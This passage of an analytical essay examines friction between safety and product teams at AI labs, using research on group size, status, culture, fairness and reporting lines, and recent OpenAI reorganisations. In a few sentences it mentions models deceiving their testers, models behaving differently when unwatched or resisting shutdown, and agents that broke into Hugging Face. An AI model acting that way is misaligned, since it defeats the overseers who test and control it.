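Experiments support the basic prediction. Geoffrey Leonardelli and Brewer reported in 2001 that minority members identified more with their group than majority members did. Moscatelli, Hewstone and Rubini (2017), in *Different Size, Different Language?*, found the same with 142 students. They told the students that a test had revealed their style of processing information, and that about 20, 50 or 80 percent of the people in the session shared it. On a seven-point scale, identification with the group averaged 5.29 in minorities, 4.58 in majorities and 4.54 in groups of equal size. The gap between minorities and majorities is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for one piece of information about strangers.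 The students saw no difference in prestige between small and large groups, so status probably doesn't explain the gap.

In the same experiment, students described how someone had given their own group 2 seconds of an unpleasant noise, a dentist's drill, and the other group 26. Members of majorities mainly praised their own side. Members of minorities did that too, but they also described the other side's faults in more general terms than its virtues. For example, "they are selfish" is more general than "they gave us 26 seconds". Product managers would find it much harder to answer an evaluator who calls them reckless than one who complains that they cut last month's testing to four days.

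A smaller team may not be seen as more trustworthy if it is only slightly outnumbered. In the two experiments of *Optimal Distinctiveness Signals Membership Trust*, people considered members of a minority more trustworthy than members of a majority when the minority made up 20 percent of the total, but not when it made up 45 percent. In the second experiment, they also preferred to join the 20 percent minority, even though the majority had more power.

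Moscatelli and colleagues mention two other explanations for favouritism in small groups. Outnumbered people may feel insecure and compensate by favouring their own side, or their small number may make them think about the group more often. A lab could test these explanations by guaranteeing its safety team's budget for two years. This should reduce favouritism if insecurity causes it, but make little difference if the cause is how often members think about the group.

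### Size, status and legitimacy

Small groups in workplaces often differ from large ones in status too. *Ingroup bias as a function of salience, relevance, and status* (Mullen, Brown and Smith, 1992) pooled 137 tests of whether people favour their own group. The average bias was moderate, and it was stronger when a group's relative size made it stand out. Higher-status groups were more biased than lower-status ones when experimenters had invented the groups, but slightly less biased when the groups were real. Results from invented groups may therefore not hold for a low-status safety team.

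Lower-status groups also showed more bias on attributes that had less to do with what separated the groups. For example, a safety team that keeps losing arguments about launches might take comfort in believing that its members are better read than the product team's.

Relative size seems to matter less when people are already thinking about groups. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise Pechar and Kranton's meta-analysis as finding that only minorities discriminated more when nothing drew attention to the groups. When researchers did draw attention to them, minorities and majorities behaved much alike. The difference between a small safety team and a large product team should therefore be clearest in quiet weeks, and less clear during a row over a launch, when both sides are already thinking in terms of teams.

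The evidence on unfairness is more relevant to the identity account. Bettencourt and Bartholow (1998), in *The Importance of Status Legitimacy for Intergroup Attitudes Among Numerical Minorities*, gave 243 students a fake test of social skill and randomly divided them into a "High Group" and a "Low Group". In each session, one group had a quarter of the students and the other had three quarters. A second fake test either confirmed the ranking or showed the Low Group doing better. When the Low Group did better, the experimenter admitted this was odd but kept the groups as they were. The students then rated two short essays, one supposedly from each group.

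Among small groups, those with high status favoured their own side more than those with low status by 1.41 standard deviations when the ranking seemed deserved, but by only 0.10 when it seemed undeserved. In large groups, the difference was about one standard deviation in both cases (0.94 and 1.07). Small groups apparently pay more attention to whether their standing is fair, so a perceived injustice would probably matter more to a safety team of 20 in a lab of 1,000 than to a team of 500.

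The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The combined effect of size, status and legitimacy only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the second test barely changed students' ratings of the ranking's legitimacy, which averaged 3.61 and 3.30.

Bettencourt and Bartholow also found that members of high-status groups identified more with their group than members of low-status groups did (4.41 versus 3.41 on a six-point scale). A small, low-status team's size therefore strengthens its members' identification, while its status weakens it. Small, high-status teams should have the strongest identity. In a 1992 study by Naomi Ellemers and colleagues, members of high-status minorities were proud of their group and reluctant to let it expand. A prestigious alignment team might likewise resist a merger with safeguards engineers, even if it would give safety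 staff more influence.

### How often each side meets the other

The ratio between two teams would affect their relations even if nobody identified with either. If a company had 50 safety staff, 1,000 product staff and 500 working relationships, each between one person from each team, a safety employee would have an average of 10 such relationships (500/50) and a product employee would have 0.5 (500/1,000). The sociologist Peter Blau built a theory of relations between groups on this kind of arithmetic in 1977.

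Suppose one relationship in ten goes badly in a given month. If each safety employee has exactly ten relationships and they go wrong independently, the chance of at least one going badly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. On the product side, the 50 bad relationships can affect at most 50 people, or 5 percent. Most of the safety team would spend part of the month in a dispute, while at least 950 product employees would have no dispute with the safety team.

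If the company surveyed everyone, it would find that about 83 of 1,050 people, or 8 percent, had a bad relationship, and it might conclude that relations were excellent. It would have to report the two teams' results separately to find the problem. Executives who hear from both teams might also think that safety staff exaggerate, even though both teams are describing their own month accurately.

Relative team size also affects how much each side knows about the other. A safety employee who deals with ten product managers will probably find some of them helpful and can see that they differ. A product manager who has met only one evaluator, and argued with them, has nobody else to judge evaluators by. So the larger team could hold the cruder stereotype even though it experiences less conflict.

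Averages can hide how unevenly these relationships are spread across employees. If 25 launch managers handle all 500, each deals with 20 safety staff and has more such relationships than any evaluator. The conflict would then be intense on both sides of the launch process, and the other 975 product employees would hear about it second-hand, if at all.

If the number of launches fixes the number of relationships between safety and product staff at 500, doubling the safety team to 100 halves each member's share to five. If each new member instead brings ten new relationships, the total rises to 1,000, and each product employee now has one on average. Product staff would then deal with the safety team twice as often and might report more conflict, even though no single relationship had got worse.

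### Equal camps and small minorities

People also argue in groups smaller than a department, such as the one that prepares a launch, and a manager can choose how many evaluators and product managers to put in each group. In *A theory of subgroups in work teams* (2012), Andrew Carton and Jonathon Cummings distinguished subgroups based on identity, resources and knowledge. They then studied 326 work teams at a multinational company in *The impact of subgroup type and subgroup configurational properties*. Teams performed worst when they contained exactly two subgroups based on identity, and they did better when such subgroups were unequal in size. When subgroups were based on knowledge, teams did better if the subgroups were equal in size, and better with three or more than with two.

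Two equal camps may fight more openly because either could win and neither can ignore the other. Two evaluators among ten product managers know they will lose a vote, so they may save their objections for the most serious cases or take them to an executive. The group could then perform better by the company's usual measures but become worse at noticing danger.

Evaluators and product managers differ in both identity and knowledge. A manager who puts six of each in the launch group would help it use what both sides know, but could also create two evenly matched factions. Adding a third kind of specialist, such as a security engineer, might help, since the group would have more kinds of knowledge and would no longer divide neatly in two.

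Studies that measured conflict directly give less reason to avoid equal numbers. In 2006 Jeffrey Polzer and colleagues studied 45 student teams of six and found the most conflict when three members were at each of two universities. Conflict was moderate with two members at each of three, and lowest when all six were in different places. But none of their teams had a majority and a minority. O'Leary and Mortensen (2008), in *Friends and Enemies Within*, filled that gap with 62 six-person student teams, who spent about three weeks writing a report. Some teams worked at one university and others were split between one in the United States and one in Canada:

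| How the six members were divided | Number of teams | Conflict (1 to 5) | Closeness to the team (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one site | 19 | 1.82 | 3.78 |
| Five and one | 15 | 1.69 | 3.71 |
| Four and two | 11 | 2.23 | 2.96 |
| Three and three | 17 | 2.19 | 3.07 |

Conflict depended on whether the smaller site had more than one person. Whether the sites were equal in size made almost no difference. In the four-and-two teams, students at the two-person sites rated conflict at 2.53, which, given the team average, implies about 2.1 at the four-person sites, though with so few teams this difference could be chance. There was a clearer difference in how close students felt to their team, which averaged 2.32 at the two-person sites and 3.15 at the larger and equal sites. One student at a two-person site complained that the four students at the other site had "threatened to 'out-vote'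 us on several key decisions".

On this evidence, a lone evaluator in a product group should cause less friction than a pair. O'Leary and Mortensen checked whether teams had simply ignored their distant member, and found that teammates rated that person's contribution and influence about as highly as anyone else's. But the students at the two sites had the same goal and no planned difference in expertise, whereas a lone evaluator has a different job from the rest of the group and may avoid friction by objecting less.

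### Counting safety staff

Published headcounts are harder to use than these calculations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) and that about 16 remained. Thirty people is about 4 percent of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023. That is well below the 20 percent minorities in the experiments, and it is unclear whether members of such a small group would feel elite or marginal.

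Kokotajlo's count was one former employee's estimate, and it covered only one kind of safety work. Other staff worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, and some former members of the Superalignment team could continue similar projects on other teams. A count based on team names would have recorded those former members as losses, even if the total number of people whose work made models safer had grown.

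The measured share of safety staff can easily change tenfold depending on who counts. A lab of 2,000 people might have 20 alignment researchers, 60 evaluators, 150 safeguards engineers and 170 people who review misuse reports. Safety staff make up 1 percent of the company if only the alignment researchers count, 4 percent with the evaluators, 11.5 percent with the safeguards engineers as well, and 20 percent with everybody. A company that wants to look responsible will prefer the 20 percent figure, and a critic will prefer the 1 percent figure. For the identity account, the right figure depends on whom the staff regard as "safety people", which a personnel database can't show.

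The 2024 figures are also too old to describe today's labs. A useful comparison would need a count from each lab, taken on the same date and using the same definition.

Even an accurate headcount would mislead now that AI agents do much of the technical work. Ten evaluators whose agents run tests day and night may examine more than 100 evaluators could by hand, provided they have enough computing power. A rival lab's larger team of 40 evaluators may find less if it has little computing power. Each team's share of computing power would then be a better guide to what it can do than its share of the staff.

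Agents can also increase contact between the teams without changing either team's headcount. If they let product staff prepare four times as many launches, each evaluator has four times as many to judge. Agents can run the extra tests, but if people still make the final decision, evaluators will have four times as many occasions to disagree. A lab that wants to know how much strain its safety team is under should therefore count the launches each evaluator has to judge, as well as the evaluators.

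## How national and company culture change the predictions

Two evaluators with the same workload may react differently when an executive overrules them, partly because they grew up with different ideas of what a boss is entitled to do. Fernández-Salinero and Topa suggested that conflict is more likely where power distance is low, meaning that people don't readily accept unequal power. They studied only one university, so they couldn't test this, but other researchers have compared countries. Companies also have their own cultures, which may matter more in an AI lab than employees' nationalities.

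### Favouritism in 18 societies

*Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* (Fischer and Derham, 2016) pooled 269 samples with 21,266 people from 18 societies. Some studies used invented groups like Tajfel's, and others used real ones. On the paper's measure, zero means people treat both groups alike. The average was 0.37, a moderate bias towards people's own group.

The culture data came partly from scores that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, derived from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. One of these, uncertainty avoidance, describes how far people in a society try to avoid uncertain situations by setting up formal rules. Each extra point on its scale of roughly 0 to 100 was associated with 0.004 more bias. A group tells its members who they are and how to behave, which probably appeals most to people who dislike uncertainty.

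If that is the reason, uncertainty could strengthen team loyalty in a lab even when nobody feels unfairly treated. A safety researcher whose department has had three heads in two years may grow more loyal to the one small group that still seems stable.

The effect of national culture is small. The United States scores 46 on uncertainty avoidance and Japan 92, so bias should be about 0.18 higher in Japan. In the data it was lower, at 0.31 in Japan and 0.46 in the United States, but there were only two Japanese samples, and the true Japanese average could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.23 to 0.84. Britain and the United States supplied 154 of the samples. Their similar uncertainty avoidance scores predict a gap of only 0.04, yet American participants showed twice as much bias as British ones (0.46 and 0.23). Perhaps researchers in the two countries tended to study different kinds of group.

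Differences between societies accounted for 8.75 percent of the variation in bias. The status of the groups, and whether they were real or invented, explained about 71 percent of this between-society variation, and uncertainty avoidance explained 79 percent of the rest. Uncertainty avoidance therefore accounts for roughly 2 percent of the total variation (0.0875 × 0.29 × 0.79).

Individualism (how far people see themselves as independent of groups) made no reliable difference to the overall level of bias. But when the groups were real, people were more biased in societies that scored lower on a related measure called autonomy. A safety team is a real group, so favouritism might be stronger in a lab in such a society. The finding is fragile, though, because two other measures of much the same idea showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant.

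*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* tested three other explanations for why favouritism varies between countries (material security, religiosity and exposure to disease) and found no support for any of them. In *PSA008*, a much larger study, the Psychological Science Accelerator aims to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations and compare bias towards an invented group with bias towards a cousin and a fellow citizen.

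### Loyalty to people and loyalty to a category

Culture may also change what group loyalty is based on. Masaki Yuki argued in 2003 that social identity theory, which emphasizes comparisons between groups, describes North Americans better than East Asians, who tend to think of a group as a network of relationships. In Yuki's survey, Americans were more loyal to groups they saw as high in status and made up of similar people. Among Japanese respondents, loyalty depended on feeling personally connected to other members and knowing how those members were related to each other.

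An evaluator whose loyalty is to a network of personal relationships might have no particular opinion of the product team, yet be very upset by a reorganisation that separates old colleagues. Personal introductions would then improve relations with the product team more than speeches about a common mission, since an evaluator who has worked closely with a product manager already counts that person as part of the network. The identity account predicts little about such a workplace because it depends on comparison between teams.

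Maricopa Community Colleges' *Group Interactions and Culture* summarises a related finding from 1988 by Harry Triandis and colleagues. People in collectivist cultures, where ties to groups are strong and lasting, belonged to fewer groups but were more committed to them. People in individualist cultures moved easily between many groups. AI researchers who change employers every two years are rather like people in individualist cultures in this respect, even if they come from collectivist ones.

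Identification with the employer also seems to matter more in collectivist countries. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Eun-Suk Lee, Tae-Youn Park and Bonjin Koo found that people who identified with their organisation were more satisfied, more committed and better at their jobs, and that these links were stronger in collectivist cultures. A shared company identity might therefore influence staff more in a Seoul lab than in a San Francisco one. But the meta-analysis covered how people feel and act towards their work and employer, and devoted employees can still come into conflict with other teams.

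### Who minds being ignored

The research most directly relevant to power distance is about voice, which means having a say before someone else decides. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) compared people in the United States and Germany, where power distance is low, with people in China, Mexico and Hong Kong, where it is higher. People in both groups tended to respond worse when they had less say, for example by feeling less committed to their organisation, but the effect was larger in the United States and Germany.

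Countries differ in many ways besides power distance, so a fourth study compared employees within one culture who differed in how far they personally accepted unequal power. A similar pattern appeared in their work attitudes and job performance. An experiment by Van den Bos, Brockner and van den Oudenalder is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned people to situations that went against their national culture. People reacted less strongly to having no voice when either the culture or the situation emphasised high power distance.

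Managers can therefore change these reactions, perhaps without noticing. If the chief executive opens every launch review by stating a preference, evaluators may come to see being overruled as normal and mind it less. The meetings would become calmer even though nobody had dealt with the evaluators' concerns.

People who accept hierarchy may also object to different things. *Voice or Consistency?* compares voice (having a say) with consistency (managers applying the same rules every time), because people high in power distance tend to prefer strict structures. By this reasoning, an evaluator who accepts that executives decide might not mind being left out of a meeting, but would resent executives waiving a testing rule for one favoured product.

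A 2013 meta-analysis by Ruodan Shao and colleagues, covering 32 countries and regions, found that fair treatment was more closely related to how employees felt and behaved at work in countries with low power distance, high individualism or high uncertainty avoidance. Most of the leading labs are in the United States, where low power distance predicts a stronger relationship but fairly low uncertainty avoidance predicts a weaker one.

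This evidence supports part of Fernández-Salinero and Topa's remark. Where power distance is low, people probably mind more when nobody asks their opinion. But none of these studies measured conflict between teams. Low power distance could even reduce conflict if staff complain early enough for managers to fix the problem.

People also don't voice every grievance they have. Imagine two offices with 100 safety staff each. In the first, 40 feel unfairly treated and three quarters of them say so, which makes 30 complaints. In the second, where people defer more to their bosses, 30 feel unfairly treated and a fifth of them say so, which makes six. An executive who counts complaints will think the second office's problem is a fifth the size of the first's, when it is three quarters the size. Confidential surveys help, but people may play down their discontent in those too.

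### Korean and foreign staff in Seoul

*How organizational justice reduces turnover intention of Korean and non-Korean employees* (Cho, Jo and Bui, 2026) reports a survey of 775 people at foreign companies in the Seoul area, conducted in July and August 2025. A quarter of them worked in information technology or communications. Respondents used scales from 1 to 5 to answer questions about fairness, conflict with coworkers, job satisfaction and plans to leave.

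All three kinds of fairness went with less conflict. The table gives the strength of each link in standard deviations, with the other two kinds of fairness held constant. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large between Korean and foreign staff if the two groups did not really differ:

| Kind of fairness | All staff | Korean (333) | Non-Korean (442) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
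| Outcomes | −0.35 | −0.34 | −0.35 | 0.78 |
| Procedures | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.27 | 0.33 |
| Personal treatment | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.03 |

Korean staff reacted more strongly than foreign staff to bad personal treatment, even though South Korea has higher power distance than the United States or Germany, which might lead one to expect a weaker reaction. Fair procedures were also more strongly linked to whether Koreans planned to stay (−0.15, against −0.04 for foreigners), though that difference fell just short of significance.

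Neither result is solid. Cho and colleagues compared 11 links across the two groups and found only one significant difference. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would still be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 percent. They did not measure power distance or any other part of culture, and "non-Korean" could mean Vietnamese, German or American. Koreans who choose to work for foreign companies may also not be typical of Koreans.

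The similarity between the two groups is more informative. Unfairness was linked to conflict to about the same extent in both, which suggests that this part of the identity account isn't specific to one country. However, conflict explained only a small part of why unfairly treated people wanted to leave. For unfair outcomes, the total link with plans to leave was −0.335, of which −0.046, or 14 percent, ran through conflict. For disrespectful treatment, the share was 8 percent. The survey questions were about coworkers in general, so the results don't show whether any of the conflict was between teams.

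### Safety staff in Chinese labs

These findings are a poor guide to China's AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Brockner and colleagues' research on voice included Chinese participants, but China was not among Fischer and Derham's 18 societies. The red-team interviews that Ren, Cheon and Li held in China are more relevant. From power-distance research, we might expect the tester whose boss hinted that the other side ought to win to accept this more calmly than an American would, but Ren, Cheon and Li didn't compare countries or measure anyone's attachment to a team.

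Safety work exists in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks. But a framework can't show whether evaluators feel ignored when a company launches a model. A lack of public resignations at a Chinese lab would be weak evidence that its safety staff are content, because they may have fewer safe ways to complain.

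### Why national averages say little about one lab

A country's score is an average, and people in the same country vary a great deal. Suppose two countries' averages for accepting unequal power differ by half a standard deviation, and scores in both follow a bell curve. For one person picked at random from each country, a guess based on nationality about which of them accepts unequal power more would be wrong about 36 percent of the time. *Voice or Consistency?* notes that critics of Hofstede have made the same objection, and that differences in power distance affect reactions to procedures within countries as well as between them.

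AI labs also recruit worldwide. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that among top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. These researchers are not a random sample of either country. Someone who left Shanghai at 22 for a doctorate in California and then joined a start-up has had years to absorb American habits, and may have moved because those habits appealed to them.

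National culture is more likely to matter when it deepens a faultline between teams. If a company's evaluators mostly worked in London and its product managers mostly in California, an evaluator could read a product manager's blunt email as American rudeness, product-team arrogance or both. Mixing nationalities within each team would prevent this, even if everyone's attitudes to authority stayed the same.

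### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, complained about the pace of launches when he resigned. His essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", also blamed the culture of the company and of Silicon Valley. He had helped to draft OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks during his three and a half years there, so he knew its formal procedures well, but he still thought they weren't enough.

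Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, watching what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he argued that this approach builds in periodic failures, which become more serious as models become more capable. He traced it to the temperament of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Mint quotes him as writing that their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

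A good argument for iterative deployment is that millions of users find faults that no test would. The approach works well when each failure is small and the company can undo the damage. If each launch had a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. A company can accept that risk if the failure is an embarrassing chatbot, but not if it is a model that nobody can shut down.

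Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow expertise from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where several safeguards must fail before anyone is hurt. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems. OpenAI answered that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. A few weeks earlier, the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad test, which supports the first claim. That is compatible with Robinson's complaint, though, because he objected to how much the company leaves to be discovered later.

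This criticism is a problem for the identity account, in which a shared company identity is the remedy. If optimism is part of that identity, an evaluator who identifies more strongly with the company may become more optimistic too. Relations with the product team would improve, but the testing might get worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought the ideal would have been to stay and fight for a different way of thinking, but the pace of work made that next to impossible. He did not describe open conflict between a safety team and a product team.

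OpenAI's pace may come more from competition than from culture. Jacob Coxon thought Anthropic's staff took the dangers more seriously than OpenAI's, but left anyway because Anthropic was in the same race. If rivals slowed down and OpenAI did not, Robinson's cultural explanation would look much stronger.

### What the companies put in writing

A company's promises are easier for outsiders to observe than its culture. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. One criterion was whether a company protects staff who speak up. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it has a whistleblower policy but its framework includes no promise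 against retaliation. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less.

Anthropic earned its score with specific commitments. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the safety policy to the executive responsible for it, and reports about that executive can go to the board. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 promises anonymous reporting too. The Emirates rank high on power distance, so nobody would have expected G42 to tie for first place based on national culture alone.

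Scores for risk culture, meaning everyday habits of noticing and discussing danger, were lower. Eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less. Nvidia got 75 percent for describing regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of trouble. xAI got 50 percent, partly for saying that it might survey its employees. Anthropic also got 50 percent, for mandatory information security training, which is useful but has little to do with whether an evaluator dares to contradict a vice president.

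Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored documents and that companies' practice may be better or worse. A company with excellent habits and a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out. An employee can use the ratings to see which promises to hold the company to. Finding out whether people believe the promises would take a confidential survey, ideally one that asked what happened to the last person who objected to a launch.

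### Why a lab can't install a safety culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against responding to low scores by adding the missing pieces, such as a hotline, a training course and a designated critic. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, the paper argues that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. On its account, culture determines which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but doesn't carry out the actions. A junior pilot in a good safety culture feels able to overrule a captain, but whether that prevents a crash depends on whether the airline has already decided that it would rather lose money on a delayed flight than fly unsafely.

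In some of the disasters they collected, somebody in the organisation had found the problem. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later when rates rose. At Meta, the chief operating officer named a conference room "Only Good News". An evaluator in such a company might report every result accurately and still have no effect on a launch.

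Appointing an official critic may not help either. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001 found that a person told to play devil's advocate had less influence than someone who really disagreed. Colleagues can discount an assigned objection as part of the job. This may be one reason product managers stop listening to evaluators, whom companies employ to object. Kroll and colleagues add that critics provide only an appearance of scrutiny unless they have independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

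The evidence of rushed work and suppressed warnings comes from organisations chosen because they had suffered disasters. Many organisations rush and ignore bad news for years without a disaster, so these cases can't show how much such habits raise the risk. A comparison with similar organisations that had avoided disaster would be more convincing.

The paper's most practical example comes from the technology industry. Large internet companies employ reliability engineers to keep their services running, and these engineers used to argue constantly with product developers who wanted to release new features. Many companies now use an error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can launch what they like until that budget runs out, after which they have to hold new launches.

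Google's textbook on the subject says the error budget removes the politics from negotiations between the two groups. Kroll and colleagues think it moves the politics to an earlier stage, when leaders agree on the limit, and that seems right. At that stage nobody knows which launch the limit will stop, so leaders can more easily agree on a fair limit. When it later stops a launch, the developers have no particular engineer to blame. Senior managers can often still override the limit, but the culture discourages this, and they have to explain any override in writing afterwards.

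An AI lab could do something similar by deciding, before training starts, which test results would delay a release. The comparison is limited because a reliability team can count many small failures, while a safety team is trying to prevent even one catastrophe. The safety team would have to base its limits on warning signs, such as how often a model deceives its testers, and people would disagree about what those signs mean. The arrangement would also work only if the person who can override the limits doesn't have a bonus that depends on the launch.

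## Reporting lines, go-betweens and leadership

Whether safety staff can enforce a limit on risky launches depends largely on who they report to. An evaluator whose manager has to ship a model will find it harder to hold that model back than one who reports to a separate safety department. But the second evaluator may hear about problems later and get on worse with the people who have to fix them.

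### Separate teams and embedded specialists

In a lab whose safety department has its own head and budget, evaluators would spend most of the day with one another and meet product managers mainly at launch reviews, when the two sides are most likely to disagree. If executives refused the department's request for chips, everyone in it would share the loss and could see who got more. The identity account therefore predicts strong team identification, a group grievance whenever executives cut the budget, and more conflict. But the department's head could take an objection to the chief executive, and no product manager would decide an evaluator's pay.

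Now the lab moves each evaluator into a product group. The evaluators share targets and late nights with the engineers, learn about design choices while these are still easy to change, and probably start to think of the product group as "we". A refused request becomes one evaluator's problem, so a group grievance is less likely, but the request is also easier to ignore. The evaluator's manager wants the launch to go ahead, and the evaluator has no ally in the room when objecting. In Asch's experiments, having an ally made people much less likely to conform.

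Nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI safety staff to a separate team or to embedded roles and measured the results, so all of this is inference. The better arrangement probably depends on the decision. Suppose developers make 100 choices that safety staff would want to change. A separate team learns of 40 in time and objects to all of them. Embedded specialists learn of 90 but object to only 45, because they want to stay on good terms with their colleagues. For everyday design choices, then, the two arrangements lead to about the same number of objections. For launches, which both groups would hear about, the separate team would work better, because it would object to every launch it thought dangerous and the embedded specialists would object to only half of them.

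A lab could therefore embed the people who design safer training methods in product teams and keep the people who judge the finished model separate. It could also seat evaluators with a product group but let the head of safety decide their pay and promotion. That would keep most of the contact between evaluators and engineers and much of the evaluators' independence, although engineers may be less frank with a colleague who reports on them to someone else.

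### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has mostly moved towards embedding. When it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, it moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought the team's separation might have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. This is roughly the identity account. But the team's main complaint had been about chips, and moving researchers to another department doesn't change how many they need.

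The Information also saw reasons for scepticism, since the new structure seemed to give Sam Altman more direct power, and OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, which was supposed to advise the board, consisted of Altman and three other directors, half the board. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a launch. So the company reduced the separation between safety staff and researchers, but within a few months it had also created a more independent check at board level.

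In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, connects the closure with a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across research and product. Despite Çıtak's title, the team's purpose was closer to building a shared organisational identity than to finding or reducing harm from models. On the identity account, its closure would be a loss, but a small one, since seven people could hardly settle what a company of thousands stands for.

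The July 2026 reorganisation affected far more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems since 2024, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). He left the company, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily.

The company's argument was about timing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes Chen's memo to staff, in which he said that the faster pace had brought "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This makes sense because, if a company releases a model two weeks after training it, an evaluator who first sees it that late can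 find a fault but can't redo the training that caused it, while one who had worked with the researchers from the start might have prevented it.

The argument for keeping safety independent of research is that when the two have separate bosses, a dispute they can't settle goes to someone above both, who hears each side's case. If they share a boss, that boss can settle the dispute without anyone higher up knowing about it. Safety staff did get a boss who knew something about their work, because Glaese had been head of alignment. But even a boss who cares about both sides has to make trade-offs between them.

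OpenAI also joined safety to research rather than to product, where Greg Brockman was running the ChatGPT business. Safety staff and researchers may come to see themselves as one group and product staff as outsiders. That could help safety staff in a dispute about a ChatGPT feature, but it would help them less in a dispute about whether to release a new model that the researchers are proud of.

### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

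In August the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the team had not been disbanded and that its leaders for each kind of danger all reported to Jain. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) carries the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

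Senior staff inside existing teams each look after one subject. As TNW points out, nobody disputes this arrangement, but people disagree about whether it still counts as a team. An organisation chart isn't enough to decide this. The team exists in the sense that matters for identification if the specialists meet every week, write a joint assessment and call themselves Preparedness, but it exists mostly in name if all they share is reporting to Jain.

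TNW's main criticism was that no single team now assessed a model's risks as a whole. A model might be slightly short of dangerous at both hacking and improving itself. Each specialist could reasonably pass it, even though it might use one ability to extend the other. Jain, the head of safety, could combine the assessments if there was time. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents in teams often ignored dangers outside their own part of a task. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, most reliably when a coordinating agent also wrote down the safety requirements. The study tested software agents, so its findings may not apply to staff, who have careers and loyalties.

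OpenAI's later decisions give the critics only limited support. In September it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to get that rating, and delayed parts of its development and launch while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Safety findings could therefore still delay a valuable model after the reorganisation. But OpenAI made both decisions soon after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when outsiders were watching it closely, so its decisions in a quieter year would be a better test.

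In October Aleksander Mądry, who had once led Preparedness, returned to OpenAI to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. Neither of them named a formal post. An adviser the chief scientist trusts may influence more decisions than a whole department. But that influence lasts only as long as Pachocki wants the advice, and an evaluator three levels down can't rely on it.

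### What the Columbia inquiry found

The best-documented argument for an independent safety organisation comes from NASA. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers asked three times during the flight for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained any.

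The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam strike but went along with the analysis. The board traced this partly to the shuttle programme paying for most of its own safety work, which made safety staff depend on the managers they were supposed to check. NASA headquarters had a safety office, but it handled policy and advice and did not direct those staff. Safety staff also couldn't do detailed analyses of their own, so they were left arguing with people who knew more than they did.

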